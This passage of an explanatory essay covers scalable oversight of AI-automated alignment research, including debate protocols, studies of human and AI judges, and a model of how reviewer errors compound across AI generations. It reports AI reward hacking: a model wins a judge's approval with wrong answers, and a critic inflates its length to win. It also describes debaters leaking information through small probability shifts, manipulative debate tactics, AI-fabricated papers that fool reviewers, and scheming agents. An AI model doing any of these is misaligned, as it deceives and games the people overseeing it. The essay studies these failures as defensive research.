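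But the AI might learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty properly, it could predict the results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Developers would struggle to find this out, because measuring how well the training carried over means judging the experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place.

AI systems do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Their success at writing is weak evidence that training on checkable tasks would also produce good judgment about safety, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and train models on those judgments directly.

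A better test would use questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. Researchers could train an AI using only checks that the non-experts understand, then ask the experts whether its answers to those questions are right. They could also use research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, so the researchers know the results and the AI doesn't. Either test could show that a training method fails. If the method succeeds, somebody still has to judge whether it would work on questions that no expert can answer.

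The alternative is to improve people's judgment of the hard tasks themselves. Developers could choose and train judges more carefully, or require agents to point out the decisions their results depend on. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough, and turn to protocols such as debate.

### How debate breaks a question into smaller ones

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the idea with an AI that has written a large change to a program, which an expert would need a long time to read in full. A second AI claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses code from an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version.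 A person can then settle the argument by looking up the version number.

Some disputes about alignment research could work the same way. If one AI claims that a training method made a model more honest, another might object that the training data contained the test questions, and a person could check this by comparing the two.

The procedure is *recursive*. One AI divides a claim into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats on that claim. The judge sees only a tiny part of the argument. This works if the opponent can tell which part is wrong.

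### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes an AI can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an example about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and 92, so she divides the range into three parts and makes three claims:

- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 31.
- It has no factor from 32 to 61.
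- It has no factor from 62 to 92.

The last claim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. Bob can discover this by trying the numbers one at a time. But if the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes, there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. A quick test can still show that the number isn't prime, so Bob would know that one of Alice's claims was false, but not which one.

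If Bob disputes a true claim, he loses. With ten claims at each of six steps, he has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the false claim by guessing. Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose spontaneously in earlier experiments on debate.

The theorem Irving formalized in Lean avoids the problem by requiring the honest debater to work through every step of the argument. But this gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters can skip most of the steps.

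### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different solution, in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and indicates whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

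Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she is right about the direction of the error. The possible reward grows with each round, so the last round, which a person judges, counts most.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice can therefore gain very little from a mistake she can't find herself.

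Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten steps, all of them true. If Bob gives each step a 95% chance of being true, the conclusion gets only about a 60% chance (0.95^10). Each estimate is off by just 0.05, which is hard for Alice to exploit, but together the errors make a true conclusion look doubtful.

An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, which means that if Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims all change by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than ρ × ε, where ρ is less than 1. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2. In the example with ten steps, changing the probability of each step by 0.05 changed the probability of the conclusion by 0.40, eight times as much. A conclusion based on many studies is more likely to be stable if it still holds when researchers leave out any one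 of them.

Bob can beat a wrong answer even when Alice's argument is unstable. Instability may lead people to reject a correct answer, but in a safety assessment that is better than accepting a wrong one. The theorem is also limited because an honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that comes up, and because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step. With ten claims, the formula contains a factor of about a million.

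Alice can make an unstable argument stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote. This is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not check whether they are. Ten papers that all rest on one mistaken theory could therefore count as ten votes.

### What newer theory adds

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has about a 26% chance of exposing an error if he picks one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance after ten independent tries.

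If Alice reports that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. He can then win the debate by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure this with a number called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ (a different quantity from the ρ above). It is about 4 when two thirds of the papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the conclusion needs all of n claims to be true, ρ is n. When the debate goes through d levels of smaller claims, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least

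1 / ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching it, so about 290 debates would give a 99% chance. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

The guarantee is also stronger than before, because it holds for each question separately instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgment comes from people's answers to questions.

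But the debaters need to agree in advance on how the smaller claims combine. In the example, the answer is whatever most of the papers support. Bob can challenge individual papers, but he can't argue that the papers share a flaw and should count as one.

Debate's assumption of two evenly matched AIs, one of them truthful, may also be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a person can check a single AI if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction of the human answers wrong, or if those answers have a certain algebraic structure. Human judgments about safety are unlikely to have that structure, so tolerance for wrong answers is the more relevant condition.

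*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies another problem. A debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. For example, an AI arguing correctly that an experiment had no coding errors could pick true facts that also make the judge trust AI systems in general. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shifts its stated probabilities by too little for anyone to object, and the shifts reveal information about an unrelated question. The amount revealed can grow with the number of rounds, even though the verdict is right. The paper proposes checking for small shifts that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy.

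Wrong verdicts during training can also cause the debaters to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. It constructs problems on which the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If d is 10, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the AI sees the correct answers except for k wrong ones, the number of mistakes can stay much closer to k.

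These are worst cases, so typical problems may be less sensitive. Lechner and colleagues also find problems that opposing debaters can't learn but cooperating ones can solve after a fixed number of mistakes. So competition may be a good way to check an answer but not always the best way to teach an AI.

### Does debate help human judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, sometimes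 the false one.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Reading a debate improved people's accuracy, while hearing from a single adviser did not. But people who read a debate were still right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had started below 50%, so they had more room to improve than people with a single adviser. Confidence was informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy.

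A debater can also gain votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

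The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so jargon used at random would probably have less effect. However, an AI trained to win debates would also keep using whatever tactics worked. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely than the others to vote for it.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference may be due to those two stories being easier to solve rather than to speaking order.

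### Does it help AI judges?

Developers can't ask people to judge millions of training examples, so they would often use a weaker, more trusted AI as the judge. The evidence that debate makes AI judges more accurate is mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other AI judges that started without an assigned belief showed no clear change. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

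Some earlier studies may have made debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments where judges did worse with a single adviser than with debate, the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser might usually give the answer it thought was right. Some studies also let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of debate's benefit came from the debaters quoting that text. Such quoting could still help in a safety assessment, where nobody has time to read all the evidence.

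Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. One AI proposed its own answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. Debate worked better than hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic.

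Debate helped in three of the five pairings of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a judge. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, so longer debates may be unnecessary when a model is only checking answers.

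In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

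The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop there. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing more and more, until the team limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of cheating probably happens by default. The limit fixed the problem, but it also stops a critic from properly explaining a complicated objection.

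The AIs could also cooperate instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told two AI advisers to find their main point of disagreement and allowed them to change their minds. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. But the method assumes that the advisers are honest, and the experiment covered only questions on which they disagreed at first and at least one of them was right. If both advisers make the same mistake from the start, they have no disagreement to resolve.

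All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. The results therefore provide little evidence about debates over whether an AI is safe. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar protocol in production.

### The judgments that debate leaves

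One of Bowkis and colleagues' two objections to using debate for overall safety assessments is that some of the smaller questions an assessment is broken into will still be fuzzy. A debate about whether agent N+1 is scheming might depend on how relevant a certain model organism is. Experts could disagree about this, but the protocols assume that a person can answer the final question correctly. A wrong answer could undermine every assessment that cites the experiment.

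Debate can still help if it splits a question into smaller ones that are each easier to judge. For example, it is easier to settle whether a detector works on a second model organism, trained in a different way, than whether agent N+1 is scheming. Nobody has yet shown how often questions in alignment research can be split this way.

The other objection is that existing protocols lack a satisfactory way to combine the answers. In the original form of debate, the smaller claims fit together like the steps of a proof, so if they are all true, the conclusion is too. In a safety assessment, the answers are correlated probabilities, so judges could get every smaller question right and still combine the answers badly.

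Prover-estimator debate deals with part of this. Bob, the estimator, states the probability of each claim given the answers to the earlier ones, so he can lower his estimate for a second paper if the first turns out to be wrong. But he can do this only if he recognizes that the two papers are connected. The voting method that makes arguments stable also assumes that the evidence is independent.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on one another, using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks that safety engineers already use. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to read. To check whether these studies were faithful to the original papers, another AI would try to predict the papers' conclusions from them, with better predictions earning a higher score. If the original papers shared a mistaken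 assumption, though, a faithful condensed version would probably contain it too.

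## How do reviewer errors compound when AI research trains the next AI?

Human reviewers, AI reviewers and debates all let some errors through. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, findings that pass review help to shape agent N+1, which then does the research on agent N+2. An error that reviewers miss can therefore do more damage than it would if people used each finding only once. The next round may start with a worse researcher, and with a worse reviewer too if agent N+1 also reviews papers.

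Nobody has measured how quickly errors would build up this way. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can still show what the answer depends on.

### How far can people trust a paper that passes review?

Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 are sound. A reviewer accepts 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones, so it is right nine times out of ten. But because 900 of the papers are unsound, it accepts 90 of each kind, and only half of the accepted papers are sound.

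Suppose a paper must also pass a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, 90% of the accepted papers are sound. But if the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict 80% of the time and judges for itself otherwise, it approves 82% of the unsound papers that the first reviewer let through, and the extra review achieves very little.

| Review process | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
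|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two independent reviewers | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two reviewers, one copying 80% of the time | 88 | 74 | 54% |
| One reviewer, after authors learn to get half of the unsound papers accepted | 90 | 450 | 17% |

This can happen without real reviewers copying each other, because both may find the same mistakes convincing. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among AI judges, which would make the share about 76%.

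The result also depends heavily on how good the papers are before review. If half of them were sound, a single reviewer would be enough to reach 90%. Nobody knows what share of AI-written alignment research is sound. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist in which four of seven finished manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Seven manuscripts from one older system are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest reviewers can't assume most papers are sound.

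In the last row of the table, authors have adapted to the reviewer. This can happen without intent, because training authors on a reviewer's approval also rewards the mistakes the reviewer misses. Assuming that half of the unsound papers get through is not extreme. In the BadScientist experiment, some AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, though an AI had written those papers to deceive.

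A second reviewer helps much more if the authors have never adapted to it. If it still accepts only 10% of unsound papers, it cuts the 450 unsound papers to 45, and the share of accepted papers that are sound recovers from 17% to 64%. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep at least one reviewer whose verdicts they never use in training.

Reviewers can also be more accurate if they see records of the work behind a paper. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two AI research systems in which auditors identified problems with 54% accuracy from the manuscripts alone and 82% accuracy when they also had those records.

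### When does each generation have more errors than the last?

To follow errors from one agent to the next, let x be the share of agent N's findings that contain an undetected flaw. Three other quantities determine the share for agent N+1:

- *g* is the number of flaws in the next generation's findings that each inherited flaw leads to, on average.
- *a* is the share of findings with new flaws that have nothing to do with inherited ones.
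- *c* is the share of all these flaws that a check outside the loop catches. "Outside" means that the check's accuracy doesn't depend on the research it is checking, or on any AI which that research helped to train.

The next generation's share of undetected flaws is then

x′ = (1 − c)(gx + a).

Suppose g is 1.2 (ten inherited flaws become twelve) and a is 0.02. The table shows what happens if the first agent's findings have no flaws.

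| Generations later | Undetected flaws if c = 0.5 | Undetected flaws if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 26.1% |

When the outside check catches half of the flaws, the formula becomes x′ = 0.6x + 0.01. The share of flawed findings then settles at 2.5%, where x′ equals x, even if it starts much higher. If 10% of the first agent's findings were flawed, the share would fall to about 3% within five generations.

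When the check catches only a tenth, the formula becomes x′ = 1.08x + 0.018, and the share rises every time. The share of flawed findings can't exceed 100%, so the formula is useful only while x is fairly small.

The boundary between the two cases is easy to find. Inherited flaws die out only if each one leads to fewer than one flaw that survives the check:

(1 − c)g < 1, which means c > 1 − 1/g.

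The outside check has to catch more than about 17% of flaws if g is 1.2, more than half if g is 2, and more than 80% if g is 5. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of people need to be immune before a disease stops spreading, where g is the number of people each case infects.

Staying above the threshold isn't enough to make the research reliable. The share of undetected flaws settles at

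(1 − c)a / (1 − (1 − c)g),

which is very large when c is only just above the threshold. At c = 0.2 it is 40%, at c = 0.3 about 9%, and at c = 0.9 about 0.2%. A small improvement in a weak outside check can therefore matter a great deal.

The formula treats all flaws alike, but their effects vary widely. A wrong number in an appendix may affect no later papers, while a false belief about how to detect scheming could affect hundreds. The average could be low even if a few flaws are of the second kind.

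### Why a proof kernel counts as an outside check

If agent N's faulty research teaches agent N+1 that an invalid kind of argument is valid, agent N+1 may use that argument as an author and approve it as a reviewer. Lean's kernel doesn't learn from the agents' research, so flaws in that research can't change which proofs it accepts.

Unless the kernel is exploited, c is close to 1 for invalid steps in formal proofs. It is close to 0 for misformalizations, and 0 for experiments and ordinary-language arguments. If a tenth of all flaws in alignment research were invalid proof steps, a perfect kernel would catch only that tenth, and with g at 1.2 the rest would still multiply.

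Within those limits, a kernel helps catch flawed proofs that are written convincingly. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski describes asking AI systems for help with technical problems and getting plausible-looking proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. He took longer to find the flaws in newer models' proofs. He could still ask a model for a computer-checkable version, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one.

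Other outside checks are less independent of the loop. People can write a benchmark that agents never see, but they may have chosen what to test based on AI-written papers. Human experts can review a safety assessment, but if they rely on an AI's summary of it, the summary may leave out the problem.

### How errors reach the next generation

Errors pass most directly from one model to the next through training data. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the examples that trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, any gap in Sonnet's standard of good behaviour could have carried over to Opus, though nobody tested for this.

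OpenAI has documented a small flaw that spread across several generations of its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to small incentives in training. The reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

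According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. But mentions also rose in answers that didn't use the personality. Developers often reuse a model's highly rated answers as training examples, so a habit rewarded in one setting can end up in the training data for every setting. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

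The model's habit of using the word "goblin" was harmless, but how it escaped notice is worrying. OpenAI explains that a model bug usually shows up as a sudden change in some test or training measurement, and this one didn't. People eventually noticed it because "goblin" is a conspicuous word. If a model had a habit of trusting a certain kind of experiment too much, there would be no such word to reveal it.

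The goblin case also involved the reward. Developers often train a *reward model*, an AI that scores answers, and use its scores to train other models. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to papers that state firm conclusions, every agent trained with it may learn to overstate its results, and comparing the agents wouldn't reveal the problem.

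Errors can also spread through the measures researchers use to judge progress. People now design most of these measures, including the score in Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers, and agents try to do well on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own measures eventually. A flaw in an agent's measure would then affect all later research that optimizes for it.

Suppose agent N designs an honesty test that counts "I'm not sure" as an honest answer to any question. A training method that made models say they were unsure about everything, including things they know, would score very well on the test. Agent N+1, trained with that method, might then write a new honesty test and check it against the old one. The two tests would agree, and people might take that as evidence that both were right.

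A later generation can also inherit an assumption without training, by reading earlier papers and building on them. Voevodsky's faulty lemma spread this way among human mathematicians for years. Such an assumption does the most damage when an assessor combines results from many papers that all depend on it.

### Ten papers that rest on one theory

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers that share a theory, the *persona selection model*, which is roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. How much should the ten papers reassure people that agent N+1 isn't scheming?

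Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% estimate that agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper reports one test, and the agent passes all ten. If the theory is right, an agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming agent passes each test half the time, independently of the others. A scheming agent would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. An assessor who takes the theory for granted should lower the estimate to about 1 in 9,000.

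Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 ≈ 0.201.

The estimate that the agent is scheming should be

(0.1 × 0.201) / (0.1 × 0.201 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%,

or about 1 in 46. That is 200 times higher than the estimate from the assessor who took the theory for granted, though both used the same ten results.

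Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so more papers based on it would barely reduce that risk. Even after 1,000 of them, the estimate would be about 2.2%. A single test of the same quality that didn't depend on the theory would halve that estimate. Research leaders who want a reliable assessment should therefore prefer one study with different assumptions to hundreds with the same ones, but automation makes the hundreds much cheaper to produce.

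This calculation was possible only because the shared theory was known. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some connections between papers will be hard to find, and that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins, then places a third to show heads if the first two match and tails if they don't. Any two of the three coins are independent, but once you have seen two, you know the third. An auditor who compared papers only in pairs could miss such a connection.

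Failures can also become linked suddenly. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using estimates of how often borrowers default together, which they had made while house prices were rising. When prices fell across the United States, far more borrowers defaulted at once than the estimates allowed for. Papers that assume an agent can't do gradient hacking could similarly fail together if an agent became able to do it.

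Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can handle such problems by having them forecast sets of events known to be correlated. The task would be crisp because researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened. It would show whether agents can combine correlated evidence in general, but not whether they would spot an unstated assumption in alignment papers.

### What happens when authors and reviewers adapt to each other?

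In the reviewer arithmetic, authors adapted while the reviewer stayed the same. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which both sides change. Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, designed to please reviewers, and *exploratory* research, which takes more resources and whose value is harder to recognize. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and judging them by proxies, such as whether a paper has all the usual experiments. Over time, both sides move towards the choices that benefit them more.

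The researchers invented these numbers to illustrate how the model works, with an accepted paper worth 1 to its author:

| Type of research | Cost to the author | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Chance of acceptance, proxy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

If every reviewer is careful, exploratory research yields 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented research yields 0.35, so authors explore. If every reviewer uses proxies, exploratory research yields 0.25 and acceptance-oriented research yields 0.55. Authors switch to acceptance-oriented research once proxies account for more than a quarter of reviews, so the decline can start while most reviewing is still careful.

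Papers written for acceptance add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better to judge by proxies. The community therefore settles into one of two stable states, in which either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors aim for acceptance and reviewers use proxies. Nobody can escape the worse state alone, because an author who explores will mostly get rejected and a reviewer who checks carefully will be overwhelmed.

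Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both the good state, where papers are exploratory, and the bad state, where they are acceptance-oriented, so publication counts look the same. But if an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one is worth 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the good state and 0.39 in the bad one.

An institution can move the community out of the bad state by paying for careful audits that decide which papers are accepted. Authors prefer exploratory work only when they are judged by proxies less than a quarter of the time, so the audits must cover more than three quarters of papers to guarantee recovery. Rewarding careful reviewers also works. The reward can eventually stop, but if it stops too early, the community returns to the bad state.

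The most important result for AI agents is that producing papers faster can undermine careful review, even if nothing was wrong with the reviewers. If authors can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time an exploratory one takes, the two papers have a total payoff of 0.70 even when every reviewer is careful, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory one, so the good state is no longer stable.

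Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast of what any conference will do. The outcome depends on the model's invented numbers. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 to science, for example, the "bad" state would be the better one. The model also describes people or machines that imitate whoever is doing best, whereas AI agents would adapt mainly through training. This adaptation could happen much faster, but a developer could stop it by changing what the training rewards.

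### How fast is AI speeding up the loop?

The faster agents produce research, the harder it is for outside checks to keep up. The most detailed public estimate of the speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had sped up progress to 1.9 times the historical rate, measured between March 2024 and October 2025.

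Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

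Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its work. But METR used free access to Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data. Even an independent assessment of a company's AI may now rely partly on that company's own AI.

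A doubling of progress probably requires much more than a doubling of research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (She works at METR but had no part in its report.) Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in methods:

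2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Both figures are very uncertain, and Cotra's depends on a simple economic model.

Suppose people check half of all findings and catch every flaw in the ones they check, so c is 0.5. If agents double the number of findings and people check only as many as before, c falls to 0.25. With g at 1.2 and a at 0.02, the share of undetected flaws would then settle at 15%, up from 2.5%. If the number of findings tripled instead, c would fall to the threshold of one sixth, and the share would keep growing.

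METR's estimate doesn't fit directly into this calculation because it concerns benchmark scores, not the number of findings. It also doesn't show whether alignment research has sped up. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

AI research may keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outside reviewers could use AI to keep pace, but the more they rely on it, the less independent their checks become.

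### Won't people discount research they distrust?

People who know that AI-written papers contain hidden errors can give them less weight. A million such papers might change an expert's mind only as much as a few thousand human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm from unreliable research is slow progress, and false confidence is a smaller danger than Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

This is partly right, but discounting papers one at a time doesn't account for their shared assumptions. Suppose the assessor hasn't noticed that the ten papers share a theory and gives each one a separate 20% chance of being worthless. A scheming agent would then seem to have a 60% chance of passing each test and a 0.6% chance of passing all ten, so the assessor would put the risk of scheming at about 1 in 1,500. This is more cautious than 1 in 9,000 but still far below the correct 1 in 46. To reach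 the correct figure, the assessor would have to treat each paper as about 70% likely to be worthless, which would be much too harsh on papers that really were independent.

Discounting AI-written research also leaves people close to what they believed before. That is safe if a developer won't deploy an agent without strong evidence that it is safe. But if the developer's leaders already think the agent is probably safe and will deploy it unless someone shows otherwise, they may discount AI-written warnings too.

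If a developer uses flawed research to choose training data or build a reward model, the flaw affects the next agent even if readers discount the research, because discounting changes only what people believe.

### Can the loop correct its own errors?

Each generation might also find more of its predecessors' mistakes than it adds. Newer models catch far more planted errors than older ones did, and Axiom's agents found a mistake in group theory that experts had missed for 40 years, though the agents had help from Lean's kernel. Suppose each inherited flaw would lead to 1.5 flaws in later work, but agent N+1 finds and removes 40% of them. Then g is 0.9, and the share of flawed findings levels off even if c is 0. That level is still high. With a at 0.02, it would be 20%, compared with 4% if g were 0.5.

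A commenter on Demski's essay makes a stronger version of this argument. If an AI produces research that sounds good but doesn't work, its ideas for improving itself shouldn't work either, so it could hardly help build anything powerful enough to be dangerous.

Demski replies that developers can quickly test whether an idea has the immediate effect they want and discard it if it doesn't, but that long-term effects are much harder to test. An AI could therefore suggest many useless improvements without doing harm, while the ones that appear to work cause trouble later. The AI would also get more feedback on short-term effects, so training would make it better at predicting those than long-term ones.

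Demski describes a software developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a written request. After testing it on a few simple examples, the developer said it was like magic, but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours as its weaknesses emerged. Demski expects that as tools improve, people will take days, then months or years, to notice such weaknesses.

g may be well below 1 for flaws that show up quickly and above 1 for flaws that take several generations to appear. The loop would then correct most of its errors but still accumulate the ones that matter most for alignment. Nobody has shown that this happens, because the slow flaws are also the hardest to study. If it does, a steady fall in visible mistakes would be weak evidence that hidden ones were falling too.

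### Which links have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured several parts of this process separately, mostly outside alignment research, but nobody has publicly measured a research error as it passes from one generation of AI to the next.

| Link in the chain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI reviewers accept unsound work | Measured with planted errors and fabricated papers |
| AI reviewers make the same mistakes as one another | Measured on quizzes, judging tasks and paper reviews, but not on safety assessments |
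| Authors learn to exploit a reviewer | Measured when Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics with an AI judge |
| Authors and reviewers drive each other towards worse work | Argued with a mathematical model and invented numbers |
| A faulty reward spreads a habit to later models | Documented by OpenAI for a habit of style |
| Flawed judgment about research passes to the next agent | Argued only |
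| AI-made measures pass their flaws to later research | Argued only |
| AI speeds up work on capabilities | Estimated by METR for one company, with most of the key evidence redacted |

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help estimate c. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team would try to find them with help from other agents. The errors the blue team missed would show which kinds of review need to improve.

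Estimating g would take a longer experiment. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same papers, except that one group's set includes a false finding. Each group would use its papers to train a small model, and the two models would then continue the research. Comparing the results would show how many later errors depend on the false finding. If one planted error regularly led to more than one new error, that would be direct evidence that errors can multiply, at least in small models.

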